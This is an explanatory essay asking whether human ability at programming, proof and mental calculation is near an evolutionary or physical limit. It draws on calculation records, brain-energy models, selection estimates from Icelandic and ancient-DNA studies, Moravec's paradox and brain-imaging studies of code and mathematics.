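# Are humans near an evolutionary optimum at programming, proof and other new symbolic tasks?

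## What would it mean for human ability to be near an evolutionary optimum?

People have proved theorems for about 2,500 years and written computer programs for about 80. In both fields, the work of a few exceptional practitioners sets the standard for what counts as good. But they come from the narrow sample of people who happened to take up mathematics or programming, with human brains and the schooling of their day, so the record doesn't show whether a far better mathematician is possible. People who study AI give opposite answers to that question, which bears on how far AI systems could go beyond human researchers.

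Proof and programming are novel symbolic tasks, meaning tasks that people do with written or formal symbols and that arose too recently for natural selection to have shaped people for them. Writing is the oldest, at a little over 5,000 years. Greek mathematicians were giving deductive proofs by the fifth century BC, and Euclid compiled the *Elements* around 300 BC. François Viète introduced algebra with letters for both known and unknown quantities in 1591. Programming in the modern sense began in the 1940s, and the first program held in an electronic computer's own memory ran in Manchester in 1948. Machine-checked proof, in which a program verifies every step of a formally written argument, started with Nicolaas de Bruijn's Automath in the late 1960s. Lean, a now widely used proof assistant, dates from 2013. Speech is far too old to count as a novel symbolic task, and so is judging which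 of two heaps is larger, which many animals can do.

### What natural selection optimises

Some heritable differences between individuals affect how many of their offspring survive, and variants that raise that number become more common. Over many generations, this process works like an optimiser, a search that keeps whatever scores higher, with the number of surviving offspring as the score. It makes genes that improve skill at finding proofs more common only to the extent that they also raise that number.

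An evolutionary optimum is the design that natural selection cannot improve on, given its measure (surviving offspring), its materials and its starting point. The materials are living cells, which need food and have to form a body by growing from a single egg. The starting point is the previous generation's body, which matters because selection moves by small steps, each of which has to be an improvement in itself. Selection can therefore get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, though a very different design might be better. In the vertebrate eye, for example, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which makes a blind spot. In an octopus the fibres run behind the retina and there is no blind spot, but no series of small improvements seems to lead from one arrangement to the other.

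Brains have a similar history. In *Evolution of the human brain*, Hofman (2014) reviews how primate brains change with size. Because related species have similar brain designs, Hofman infers that the primate brain could evolve into only a limited number of forms.

If people are at an evolutionary optimum, no small genetic change would have given them more descendants in the conditions under which they evolved. That does not imply they are near an optimum at proof. Human legs may be close to the best that selection could do for an ape that walks long distances on dry land, but the fastest human swimmers still manage only a little over two metres a second, a fraction of a dolphin's speed. The conclusion about proof needs two further premises, both open to dispute. The first is that proof draws on an ability that selection favoured, such as general reasoning. The second is that selection improved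 that ability as far as it can go, without the drawbacks of a better brain stopping it early.

### Five ceilings on one sum

Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible, and most of the confusion in the debate comes from the word "possible". *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) judges people against two standards. They look highly intelligent next to other species, but much less so, or at least much less certainly so, on a scale that runs from zero to whatever is physically possible. Several other standards lie between these two. Mental multiplication is a good task for comparing them because it is a new symbolic task with exact records.

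In the contest version, competitors multiply ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in their heads, without error and in one continuous timed run. World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024* (2024), a report on one such contest, gives 84,736,251 × 43,214,321 as a sample problem, to which the answer is 3,661,819,551,050,571. In December 2024, Aaryan Shukla, an Indian schoolboy, did ten of these in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds each, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*.

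**Today's training.** The lowest ceiling is what people reach with the methods and practice now available, and it changes over time. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, a list that enthusiasts maintain, gives the record as 13 minutes in March 2006, 4 minutes 56 seconds in June 2010 and 2 minutes 42.3 seconds in January 2019. (It gives Shukla's time as 2 minutes 25.4 seconds, ten seconds less than Guinness does.) Human genes did not change in that time. Contestants found better methods, practised more and grew in number. Khaleej Times' *Dubai* (2025) reports that Shukla had trained for two to three hours a day since the age of six. That comes to about 6,000 to 9,000 hours by the age of fourteen.

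The record has improved fivefold since 2006, so the 2006 record was far from the human limit. It works out at 78 seconds per product, yet the same list credits Johann Dase, a nineteenth-century German calculating prodigy, with multiplying two eight-digit numbers in 54 seconds, though not under modern rules. Progress has been slow since 2019, which may mean that trained calculators are now near the limit of what this kind of training can give. It may also be slow because the field is small, since only 35 people competed in the 2024 world championship. Mathematics and programming have drawn far more talent and effort, which is some reason to think that their best practitioners are closer to the limit of what training can give than the calculators of 2006 were.

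**Human genetic variation.** Someone else might train exactly as Shukla did and end up faster because of genetic differences. In this sense, the ceiling is the performance of a person with the best combination of genetic variants already present in the human population and the best training. No such person has ever lived, since reproduction reshuffles the variants in every generation, and nobody has measured how fast one would multiply. A larger working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information over seconds, would presumably help, because a mental calculator has to keep running totals while working out the next digit.

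**Biological limits.** Cells could form brains that no human genome now specifies, but those brains would also need energy. *Less is More* (2025), a paper on the computational principles of natural intelligence, attributes both how little people can process at one time and how slowly their neurons operate to the brain's energy constraints. Hofman describes a further problem with size. If every unit in a network connects to every other, *U* units need *U*(*U* − 1) connections, so the wiring grows much faster than the number of units. Real brains connect each region to fewer others, but the share of wiring still rises with size. White matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, takes up 6% of the neocortex in hedgehogs and over 40% in humans. Longer fibres also mean longer delays. In Hofman's model, a primate brain stops gaining from extra size at around 3,500 cubic centimetres, compared with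 roughly 1,350 for an average human brain, and people already have about two-thirds of the maximum processing power.

If the human brain has two-thirds of the maximum processing power in the model, it could gain at most another half of what it has now, which is not a great deal. But this limit applies only to a bigger brain on the same plan, and a brain on a different plan might have a different limit. Processing power in the model is also not a measure of skill at arithmetic or proof.

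The rate at which people turn thought into action may set a tighter limit on multiplication. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister surveyed a wide range of behaviour and found rates of about ten bits per second in nearly every case. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) defines this rate as the amount of uncertainty about a task's outcome that a person can remove each second. For typing, one can estimate it from the number of characters per second and how unpredictable they are. A sixteen-digit answer carries about 53 bits, so at ten bits per second a person would need about five seconds just to deliver it. Shukla is therefore within a factor of about three of the speed of someone who knew every answer immediately.

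That floor may be too high. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a rate of 39 bits per second for ordinary speech, which would cover 53 bits in under a second and a half. It also reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who think the ten-bit figure probably describes only deliberate thought. They argue that it doesn't apply to the control of movement, which is mostly unconscious and occupies most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord. Mental multiplication is highly deliberate, so the limit may well apply to it. But the objection suggests that neurons can carry far more information when they form a circuit dedicated to a task. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), puts their maximum firing rate at some hundreds of times a second. A circuit that did nothing but multiply could go through a hundred dependent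 steps, at a few milliseconds each, in under a second, but having one did not help any of Shukla's ancestors leave more children.

**Physical limits.** An ordinary computer chip multiplies two eight-digit numbers with a single instruction in a few billionths of a second, several billion times as fast as the human record. It also uses far less energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, so Shukla's used roughly 310 joules per product, though that energy also supported everything else the brain was doing. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts current chips at about ten trillion arithmetical operations per joule. Such a chip could therefore do about three quadrillion operations with the energy Shukla's brain used for one product. Chips are themselves far from the physical limit. The paper estimates that Landauer's limit, the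 minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow about three million times as many operations per joule, and computing that avoids erasing information might go further still.

Arithmetic favors machines, and nobody knows how much computation a good mathematical idea requires, so the ratio for multiplication does not carry over to proof. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) argues that the energy humans use to think shows only that systems this efficient can exist, and that other systems could do the same mental work with far less energy or far more.

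The task itself can limit how much anyone could improve on human performance. The sample problem has one correct answer, which a good contestant already finds, so accuracy cannot improve, but speed could improve by a factor of billions. Some games have a similar limit. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes the computer scientist Yampolskiy's example of checkers, where no player, however intelligent, can improve on the solution once the game is completely solved. Proof resembles multiplication in that a proof assistant either accepts a proof or rejects it, but mathematicians could still improve in which theorems they can prove and how quickly. In programming, a short routine can meet its specification perfectly, but a large system usually has no known best design to measure people's work against.

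### Which ceiling a forecast is about

An AI system does not inherit human genes or have to fit inside a skull. Even if the best living mathematicians were at the limit of what any brain could do, that limit would not apply to machines. Physics and the task itself do limit machines. Evidence that people are close to a task's ceiling is therefore strong evidence against a large AI lead at it, much stronger than evidence that they are close to an evolutionary optimum.

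The size of the remaining gap is harder to settle. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees no reason to suppose either that human intelligence is at or near its limit or that the limit must be far beyond it. Davidson and his co-authors go further on learning, arguing that a system could learn more than the brain does from a given amount of computation. Their reasons are that people spend only a small part of their time in focused study, that brains have to satisfy biological constraints, and that evolution is a blind search. They estimate the room for improvement at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Such a wide range is mostly judgement, and they present it as part of a rough research note. Their first reason concerns training and the other two concern the brain's design, so the estimate combines room for improvement under several of the ceilings above.

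Carlsmith argues that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He reasons that human thought, even in groups and with technology, depends on brains with tight constraints on cell count, energy, signalling speed and memory, and that other possible systems lack some or all of these constraints. He also points to the variation in ability among people and between species, and to the tasks at which machines had already matched or passed people. By contrast, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI can far exceed human performance, as it did in chess, at "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks".

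Both claims could be true, because they make different comparisons. Carlsmith compares the brain with other things that could think, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor compare human results with the best results the world allows. The brain could fall far short of what is physically possible and still do many tasks almost as well as they can be done. For programming and proof, the dispute is therefore about how much better the work could be, and how much of that improvement depends on things that brains do badly.

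## Has natural selection had time to shape people for mathematics and programming?

Programming has existed for about three human generations, and natural selection rarely changes a species much in that time. The best-known argument that people are bad at reasoning in absolute terms starts from how little time evolution has had to improve it. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in *Mind Children* (1988) to explain why computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could not see or move about as well as a one-year-old, a pattern now called Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, quotes the passage in which Moravec credits the brain's sensory and motor regions with a billion years of evolution and calls abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". If Moravec is right,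 proofs seem difficult because people have had little time to evolve the ability, not because they are especially difficult in themselves. Walking seems easy because our ancestors were evolving to move well for far longer.

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, rated the average computer of the time as about a million times more powerful than people in arithmetic, about equal to them in a few narrow kinds of reasoning, such as chess and proving theorems, and about a million times less capable in perception and movement. Moravec illustrated the gap in arithmetic with the calculation of π. William Shanks spent several years on the longest calculation by hand and reached 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. Moravec also estimated that a computer would need a billion operations per second, as many as a leading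 supercomputer could then do, to detect edges and motion as fast as a human retina does.

The computer does worse at older skills, as Moravec's explanation predicts. But three kinds of task are a small sample, and engineers built computers to do arithmetic, which partly explains the million-fold lead there.

### Skills that are both old and useful

A skill's age alone cannot explain the pattern. Basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do, as *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out. Erdil therefore argues that selection will have optimised a skill heavily only if the skill is old in evolutionary time and being better at it made a large difference to reproduction. Vision and movement meet both conditions, but communication fails the second because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its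 species communicates badly.

Erdil thinks that general reasoning, the kind that separates people from chimpanzees, is too new for selection to have optimised it much. Selection seems to have optimised research and programming even less, since they are new and being good at them brings no direct reproductive advantage. Erdil therefore expected software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics to be among the first work AI would automate, with plumbing and surgery coming later.

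A shortage of time would not matter if selection had quickly reached the best design for reasoning, as Erdil acknowledges. Erdil doubts that it did, because AI systems perform poorly on some tasks, which suggests that long optimisation produces much better designs. Erdil does not regard this evidence as decisive. It is also rather indirect, because the tasks on which AI was weakest were mostly perception and movement. Reasoning could be a simpler problem, with a good design that is easier to reach.

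### How much can selection do in three generations?

Moravec (1998), in *Escape Velocity*, wrote that modern life had changed much too fast for human biology to keep up. A standard formula from animal and plant breeding gives a rough check on that claim. The breeder's equation is

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *R*, the response, is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. *S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, and the whole population's average. *h*² is the trait's heritability, the share of its variation within a population that goes with genetic differences. *R* and *S* are usually given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread; in a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in 740 is more than 3 SD above the average. If a farmer breeds only from the heavier half of a flock of sheep,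 the parents are on average 0.8 SD heavier than the flock. If the heritability of weight is 0.3, the next generation will be on average 0.24 SD heavier than the last.

A realistic value of *S* for people comes from a study of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017). The study gave each person a polygenic score for years of education, which is a sum over about 620,000 genetic variants, each weighted by its statistical association with that trait. For each additional SD of score, women had 0.084 fewer children, against an average of 2.84, and men had 0.054 fewer, against an average of 2.73. Dividing the effect by the average gives a selection differential of −0.030 for women and −0.020 for men, or −0.025 for both together. Children's scores average midway between their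 parents', so a score behaves like a trait with a heritability of 1, and the response is also about −0.025 SD per generation.

If selection had instead favoured programming skill just as strongly, and the skill has a heritability of 0.5, the average would rise by 0.0125 SD per generation. At 29 years per generation, the 80 years of programming are about three generations, and the 5,000 or so years of writing are about 180, which the table below rounds up to 200. The table also accounts for people who never do a task, since it can hardly affect how many children they have. If 5% of people read and write, and they are otherwise typical, the selection differential for the whole population is 5% of the differential among readers. The shares of 1% and 5% are illustrative guesses.

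| Task | Generations | Share of people who do it | Rise in average ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 | everyone | 0.04 SD |
| Programming | 3 | 1% | 0.0004 SD |
| Reading and writing | 200 | everyone | 2.5 SD |
| Reading and writing | 200 | 5% | 0.13 SD |

For programming, the change is negligible either way. For writing, the change is small with 5% literacy, and few people could read for most of the 200 generations since writing began. That would have been enough time for a very large change if everyone had been literate and the better readers had consistently had more children. Deductive proof has existed for only about 86 generations, and far fewer people have ever done it than have learned to read.

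### Selection since programming began

Selection can also change an ability indirectly, by acting on a related trait. Since programming began, selection seems to have worked slightly against the genetic variants associated with education, at least in Iceland. Kong and colleagues estimate that the average genetic score for education fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. This happened mainly because people with high scores started families later. The score has no relation to the number of children if one excludes those born to mothers aged 21 or under and fathers aged 22 or under.

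The score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in schooling, so the full genetic contribution may have fallen two to three times as fast as the score. If that contribution explains 30% of the variation, and the unmeasured part behaves like the measured part, the decline is about 0.30 IQ points per decade. But measured IQ rose over much of the same period, by 3.0 points per decade between 1932 and 1978 according to a meta-analysis cited by Kong and colleagues. That is ten times as fast as the estimated genetic decline, and many researchers attribute the rise to social and technological change. So since programming began, people's surroundings have changed test scores much more than selection has, just as better methods and more practice have improved the mental multiplication record.

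Later results are less uniform. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* calculated scores for 33 traits in 409,629 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Several of the average scores shifted by around 5% of a standard deviation over 30 years of births, though emigration or uneven recruitment into the study could explain some of that. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education acted in opposite directions in men and women, as several studies of Nordic populations had also found. Kong and colleagues expect the direction and strength of the effect to depend on social conditions. They also think it reasonable to assume that selection favoured the same variants at some earlier time.

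### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Geneticists can now look for that earlier selection directly by comparing people who lived thousands of years apart. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and neighbouring parts of the Near East, including new data for 10,016 of them, and from 6,438 modern people. Variants become more or less common for many reasons besides selection, especially when populations migrate and mix. To account for this, Akbari and colleagues used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample to predict how common a variant should have been in that person's population. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If a variant kept becoming more common by more than ancestry could explain, it was probably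 under selection.

They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%, but they estimate that selection in a consistent direction caused only about 2% of the changes in the frequency of genetic variants.

Akbari and colleagues ran a similar test on polygenic scores. Over 10,000 years, the average of the score that today predicts results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 SD. The score for household income rose by 1.12 SD and the score for years of schooling by 0.63 SD. At 29 years per generation, the figure they use, 10,000 years is about 345 generations, so the intelligence score rose by about 0.002 SD per generation. At that rate it would rise by less than 0.01 SD in three generations and by about 0.4 SD in the 180 generations since writing began. Most of the rise came before anyone had proved a theorem, and the trend has been close to zero for about the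 last 2,000 years, so the 0.4 SD estimate is probably too high.

The Icelandic decline in the schooling score is about 16 times as fast as the ancient rise. If it continued, it would cancel 10,000 years of gains in a little over six centuries. The comparison is rough because the two studies weight the variants differently, but the ancient trend was clearly very slow compared with how fast selection can change such scores.

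Mistakes about ancestry could easily produce a false trend. The score for height appeared to change greatly when Akbari and colleagues left out their correction for ancestry, but not when they included it. They found the same upward trend for schooling when they used weights from studies of East Asians, in whom such errors should be unrelated to ancient European ancestry. Studies that compare members of the same family gave weaker support for this trend.

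It is much less clear what the trend meant for the people who carried the variants. Researchers measured the variants' effects in industrialised societies, and Akbari and colleagues do not know how those effects relate to traits that were useful in the past. Nobody could have measured schooling or test scores in the preliterate societies where most of this selection occurred. The variants also overlap heavily with those that lower risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and raised the intelligence score as a by-product. The score for brain volume showed no trend.

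The study follows one region through time and does not compare living groups. According to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter, and the same changes may have happened elsewhere. A 1 SD rise in a score also corresponds to much less than a 1 SD rise in ability. In the Icelandic sample, people whose education score was 1 SD higher had IQs only 3.8 points higher on average, about a quarter of an SD.

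The trend is still some evidence about evolutionary optima. If a population is at the optimum for a trait, selection works against departures in both directions, so the average stays roughly constant. The long rise suggests that people 10,000 years ago were not at the optimum for whatever these variants did, perhaps because farming was changing what worked best. They may have reached it by 2,000 years ago, when the rise levelled off, or the selection pressure may have faded.

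The findings also fit Erdil's emphasis on usefulness. Akbari and colleagues found that the variants with the strongest evidence of selection contributed more than five times as much to blood, immune and inflammatory traits as comparable variants, but no more to mental and neurological traits. Resistance to disease probably mattered a great deal for survival. The researchers think selection also acted on brain traits, but was spread over so many variants that few stand out.

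### The first species to get far enough

The slowness of genetic change also supports an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggests that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they started one because they got there first. The argument assumes that intelligence rose gradually, so that human ancestors started a civilisation soon after they became able to, and that civilisation then developed much faster than genes could change.

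The ancient DNA supports the assumption about genes. The scores related to cognition moved by at most about one standard deviation while West Eurasians went from foraging to using computers. People in the region today are probably born with much the same abilities as the first farmers there.

The assumption about timing is less secure. Modern humans appeared in Africa about 300,000 years ago, but farming began little more than 10,000 years ago. It arose independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the Ice Age, among populations whose ancestors had separated tens of thousands of years earlier. Those ancestors presumably had the necessary ability before they separated, and something else, perhaps the climate, delayed farming. If so, human ancestors passed the minimum long before anyone built a city, and selection had time to raise their ability somewhat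 above it.

Bostrom's argument also concerns only the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation. That minimum could be close to the limit for a human-like brain, in which case people would be near both. In Hofman's model, people already have about two-thirds of the processing power that a primate brain could reach. Bostrom's argument does show that being the most intelligent species so far is no reason to think people are near a limit, because the same would be true of whichever species first started a civilisation.

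### Was the paradox ever true?

Narayanan doubts both the paradox and the evolutionary explanation for it. He argues that nobody has tested whether tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for AI. Testing this fairly would mean rating a sample of all tasks by how hard each is for people and for machines, then checking whether the two ratings are negatively correlated. AI researchers instead cite the tasks that interest them. They study some tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, such as playing football, because people have shown that these can be done. They also study tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines, such as searching the web, because doing them is so useful.

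Researchers say little about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs and share prices. Among the tasks that remain, those that are harder for people will tend to be easier for machines, even if this is not true of tasks as a whole. Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox describes what the field finds worth working on and cannot predict what machines will do next. Recognising objects used to be a standard example of a task that was hard for machines, but people stopped citing it after 2012 or 2013, when neural networks running on graphics chips became good at it.

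This seriously weakens the popular form of the paradox as a rule for predicting which abilities AI will gain. It also weakens Moravec's comparison of arithmetic, reasoning and perception, since all three were tasks that interested AI researchers. AI's success in vision is less of a problem for Moravec, who had estimated how much computation vision requires and expected machines to catch up as they became faster.

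The objection weakens Erdil's version less, because that version predicts how well selection has optimised a skill, and share prices are hard to forecast for reasons that have little to do with brains. But Erdil's evidence that long optimisation leads to much better designs came from the weak spots of AI systems. Those are the examples researchers like to discuss, and such evidence can go out of date quickly. The objection does not affect the breeder's equation or Bostrom's argument, because neither compares people with machines.

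Narayanan also questions whether abstract reasoning is a separate skill at all. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which could work out how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. They succeeded only in narrow settings where their designers could specify every rule. In real situations they failed because they lacked common sense, a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines. Reasoning may be new, but it builds on what animal brains have learned to do over hundreds of millions of years, and Narayanan suggests that nothing could learn it without that foundation.

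Moravec accepted much of this. In the 1988 passage, he says that reasoning works only because much older sensory and motor knowledge supports it. In *Ripples and puddles*, he writes that people recognise written symbols the way their ancestors identified berries and mushrooms. But he did not accept that these foundations make people good at reasoning.

If reasoning is not separable from older abilities, the age of mathematics is little evidence of how well the brain suits it. A mathematician who pictures a surface, or keeps several conditions in mind while looking for a counterexample, may be relying on abilities that selection has improved for a very long time. This weakens both Moravec's explanation and Erdil's claim that general reasoning is too new to be well optimised, which assume that reasoning is only as old as its latest uses. It does not affect the calculation for programming, which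 shows only that people cannot have evolved a special ability for it, or Bostrom's argument, which is about the mind as a whole.

A new task can draw on abilities that evolved long ago, but that does not guarantee that people perform it well. Mental multiplication presumably draws on such abilities too, and the best human calculators are several billion times slower than a chip.

Narayanan offers a different explanation for the limits of reasoning, one that doesn't involve biology. Programs became so good at chess partly because they can play millions of games and find out immediately who won. Nobody can judge millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, and a system that reasons about medicine can use only what medicine has discovered. People face the same limits, so machines may not get far ahead of them in those fields. Formal proof is much more like chess, since a proof assistant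 can check any number of attempts, so Narayanan's explanation gives little reason to expect machines to stay close to people there. Programming is in between, because a computer can run thousands of tests on software in a few minutes, but it often takes months of use to find out whether the software does what people wanted.

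## What does the brain use for code and proof, and where does it run short?

No part of the human brain evolved for programming, so programmers have to use parts that evolved for something else. How good they can become depends on how well those parts suit the work. Brain imaging shows roughly which parts people use for code and mathematics, and experiments on memory and speed show what those parts do badly.

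### Old circuits with new uses

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this kind of borrowing neuronal recycling. He and Laurent Cohen described it in a 2007 paper quoted in *A cultural side effect*. On their account, a cultural invention such as reading needs a "neuronal niche", a set of circuits that already do something similar and can still change enough to take on the new task. *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* (Ciccione and Dehaene, 2026) gives reading and arithmetic as the main examples. Reading draws on circuits that recognise objects and faces, and arithmetic draws on circuits that estimate quantities. Recycling would explain why the region that responds to written words is in much the same place in people from different cultures.

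Learning a new skill may take over cortex that an old one used. According to *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, the core of the hypothesis as it applies to reading is that words and faces compete for the same patch of visual cortex. Ciccione and Dehaene disagree that a takeover is necessary. For example, people recognise masks with the circuits they use for faces, and those circuits go on recognising faces. Without that requirement, the hypothesis is harder to test, because any skill has to use some existing circuit. Researchers can still test whether the old function limits what people find easy to learn. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* reserves the word "recycling" for cases where it does, and leaves open whether some learning takes over circuits that were not in use.

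Graphs are a good test because people have drawn them for only about three centuries. Ciccione and Dehaene showed clouds of dots to 20 adults with a scientific education, each cloud for a fifth of a second, and asked whether the trend was up or down. They also asked them which way objects such as forks were tilted. Both tasks activated a region on the right side of the visual cortex, and judging the trend also activated a parietal region that people use in mental arithmetic. Earlier experiments found that people judge such trends almost as well as an ideal statistician would. But when people draw a line through the dots, they follow the long axis of the cloud, as if it were a solid object. The standard statistical method gives a different line, the one that best predicts a dot's height from its horizontal position. People therefore do very well at a new task except where it differs from an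 old one, where they make a consistent mistake.

### Which regions read code

Two brain systems seemed most likely to handle code. The language system, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds to speech and writing. It was a reasonable guess because code has a grammar and borrows English words. The multiple-demand system, a set of frontal and parietal regions on both sides of the brain, becomes active in many kinds of tasks that need attention, planning or working memory.

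Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, tested both. They scanned 24 adults who knew Python while each predicted the output of short programs. To separate reading code from doing the calculation, they also wrote each problem in plain English, and each person saw only one of the two versions. The multiple-demand system responded more strongly to code than to English, although the English versions generally took longer to answer. The same happened when 19 adults read programs in ScratchJr, a children's language made of picture blocks. The language system responded less to code than to English, and no more to ScratchJr than to made-up words. Replacing English variable names with Japanese ones didn't change the language system's response, even in people who knew no Japanese.

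Ivanova and colleagues found no region that specialised in code. Most of their participants had only a few years' experience, and specialisation might develop with more. The programs were also very short, and writing code may use different regions from reading it. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use* describes a 2020 study by Krueger and others in which writing code involved right-hemisphere regions for planning and spatial ability.

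More experienced programmers gave a similar result. In *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 people with an average of 11 years' experience as they worked out what five-line Python functions would do. They also had them do problems in formal logic and algebra, compare the meanings of sentences, and take a simple attention test. The regions active for code overlapped most with those for logic, and less, to about the same degree, with those for the other three tasks. From activity patterns in three of the code regions, the researchers could tell with 65% to 68% accuracy, against 50% by guessing, whether someone was reading a "for" loop, which repeats an instruction, or an "if" statement, which chooses between instructions. The activity therefore reflects something about the program and not just effort.

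Ivanova and colleagues emphasise an all-purpose system, whereas Liu and colleagues think that code, logic and mathematics use a distinctive part of it. The two groups measured overlap with different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Both found that the language system contributes little.

Liu and Bedny (2025), in *Learning to program 'recycles' preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms*, later scanned 22 beginners before and after a first course in Python. Before the course, activity in the students' reasoning network already differed between loops and "if" statements when they read plain-English descriptions of programs. After the course, activity in the same network also differed between the two in Python, with partly similar patterns. Rosen (2025), in *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program*, reports Bedny's suggestion that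 people might even be born with the capacity to code. The experiment cannot show that, because the students had already spent years following step-by-step instructions at home and at school. But it does suggest that the course built on representations they already had.

Code mostly bypasses the language system, which matters for how much better people could get at programming. Selection has probably worked on language for hundreds of thousands of years, and people understand speech quickly and easily, but programmers seem to get little benefit from that speed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the language system may be suited only to natural language, or that it may lose its flexibility before most people start to program. If the second explanation is right, people who learned to code as toddlers might read code more fluently than any programmer now does, but nobody has tried this.

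### Which regions judge mathematics

Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 academics of equal standing in other fields. Participants heard mathematical statements, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and statements about history and nature. They had four seconds to judge each one true, false or meaningless. The mathematicians got 63% of the mathematical statements right and 65% of the others. The other academics did equally well on general knowledge but got only 37% of the mathematical statements right (guessing would give 33%).

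In the mathematicians, all four branches tested (algebra, analysis, geometry and topology) activated the same parietal, frontal and lower temporal regions. These regions lie outside the classical language areas and largely coincide with those anyone uses for numbers and simple formulas. Difficulty cannot explain the result, because easy mathematical statements activated the regions more than hard statements about other subjects did. The mathematicians also had weaker responses to faces in areas near those that respond to numbers, which fits the idea that the two functions compete for space in the cortex.

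Judging a statement in four seconds is very different from finding a proof, which can take years. The study also compared people who were already experts with non-experts. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Ansari points out that becoming an expert might change how a person does arithmetic, or learning arithmetic might prepare the brain for higher mathematics. Ansari suggests teaching advanced mathematics to non-mathematicians and scanning them as they learn.

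Research on children comes closer to that. In *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026) scanned 53 French children at the age of five or six, and 35 of them returned for a third scan two years later. The children judged sentences such as "Three plus three is six". At the first scan, mathematical sentences already activated much the same network as in adults. Over the next two years, the network's response grew stronger and spread modestly into neighbouring tissue. The researchers don't know whether that tissue previously had a different function, so the takeover that some versions of recycling predict remains untested for mathematics. The early network also may not be innate, since children learn about numbers before they start school.

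### A genome too small to wire a brain

The human genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections, which is a separate reason to think that people meet new tasks with a general ability to learn. The genome has about three billion base pairs, and each takes two bits to record, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which is too low at two bits per base pair.) The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stored a single bit, together they would hold about 17,000 times as much information as the genome, on the figures in *Lost in translation*. Listing which of roughly 100 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

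Erdil calls this the genome information bottleneck and concludes that selection could shape only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, so the strength of each connection has to be learned from experience. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which adds up to 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations of learning over the roughly one billion seconds before age 30. Ten thousand hours of programming practice would take up less than 4% of those seconds, so most of the learning that shaped a programmer's brain came from other experience.

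A small genome can still produce a lot of structure, because a short rule can describe a large regular pattern. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome in this compressed form, and that inborn wiring lets animals learn so fast. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, make the same point with the example of a spider, which can build a web soon after birth. The bottleneck prevents the genome from listing every connection, but the genome can still give the brain strong built-in tendencies. The human brain probably learns some things much more easily than others.

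If people pick up programming with a general ability to learn, how long evolution has had to improve that ability matters more than how long programming has existed. Morfoisse and colleagues note that the network for mathematics closely resembles one in other primates. If humans and monkeys inherited it from a common ancestor, it would be at least 25 to 30 million years old. But Erdil's claim that general reasoning is too new to be well optimised is still somewhat persuasive, since whatever separates human reasoning from a chimpanzee's has had only about six or seven million years to develop.

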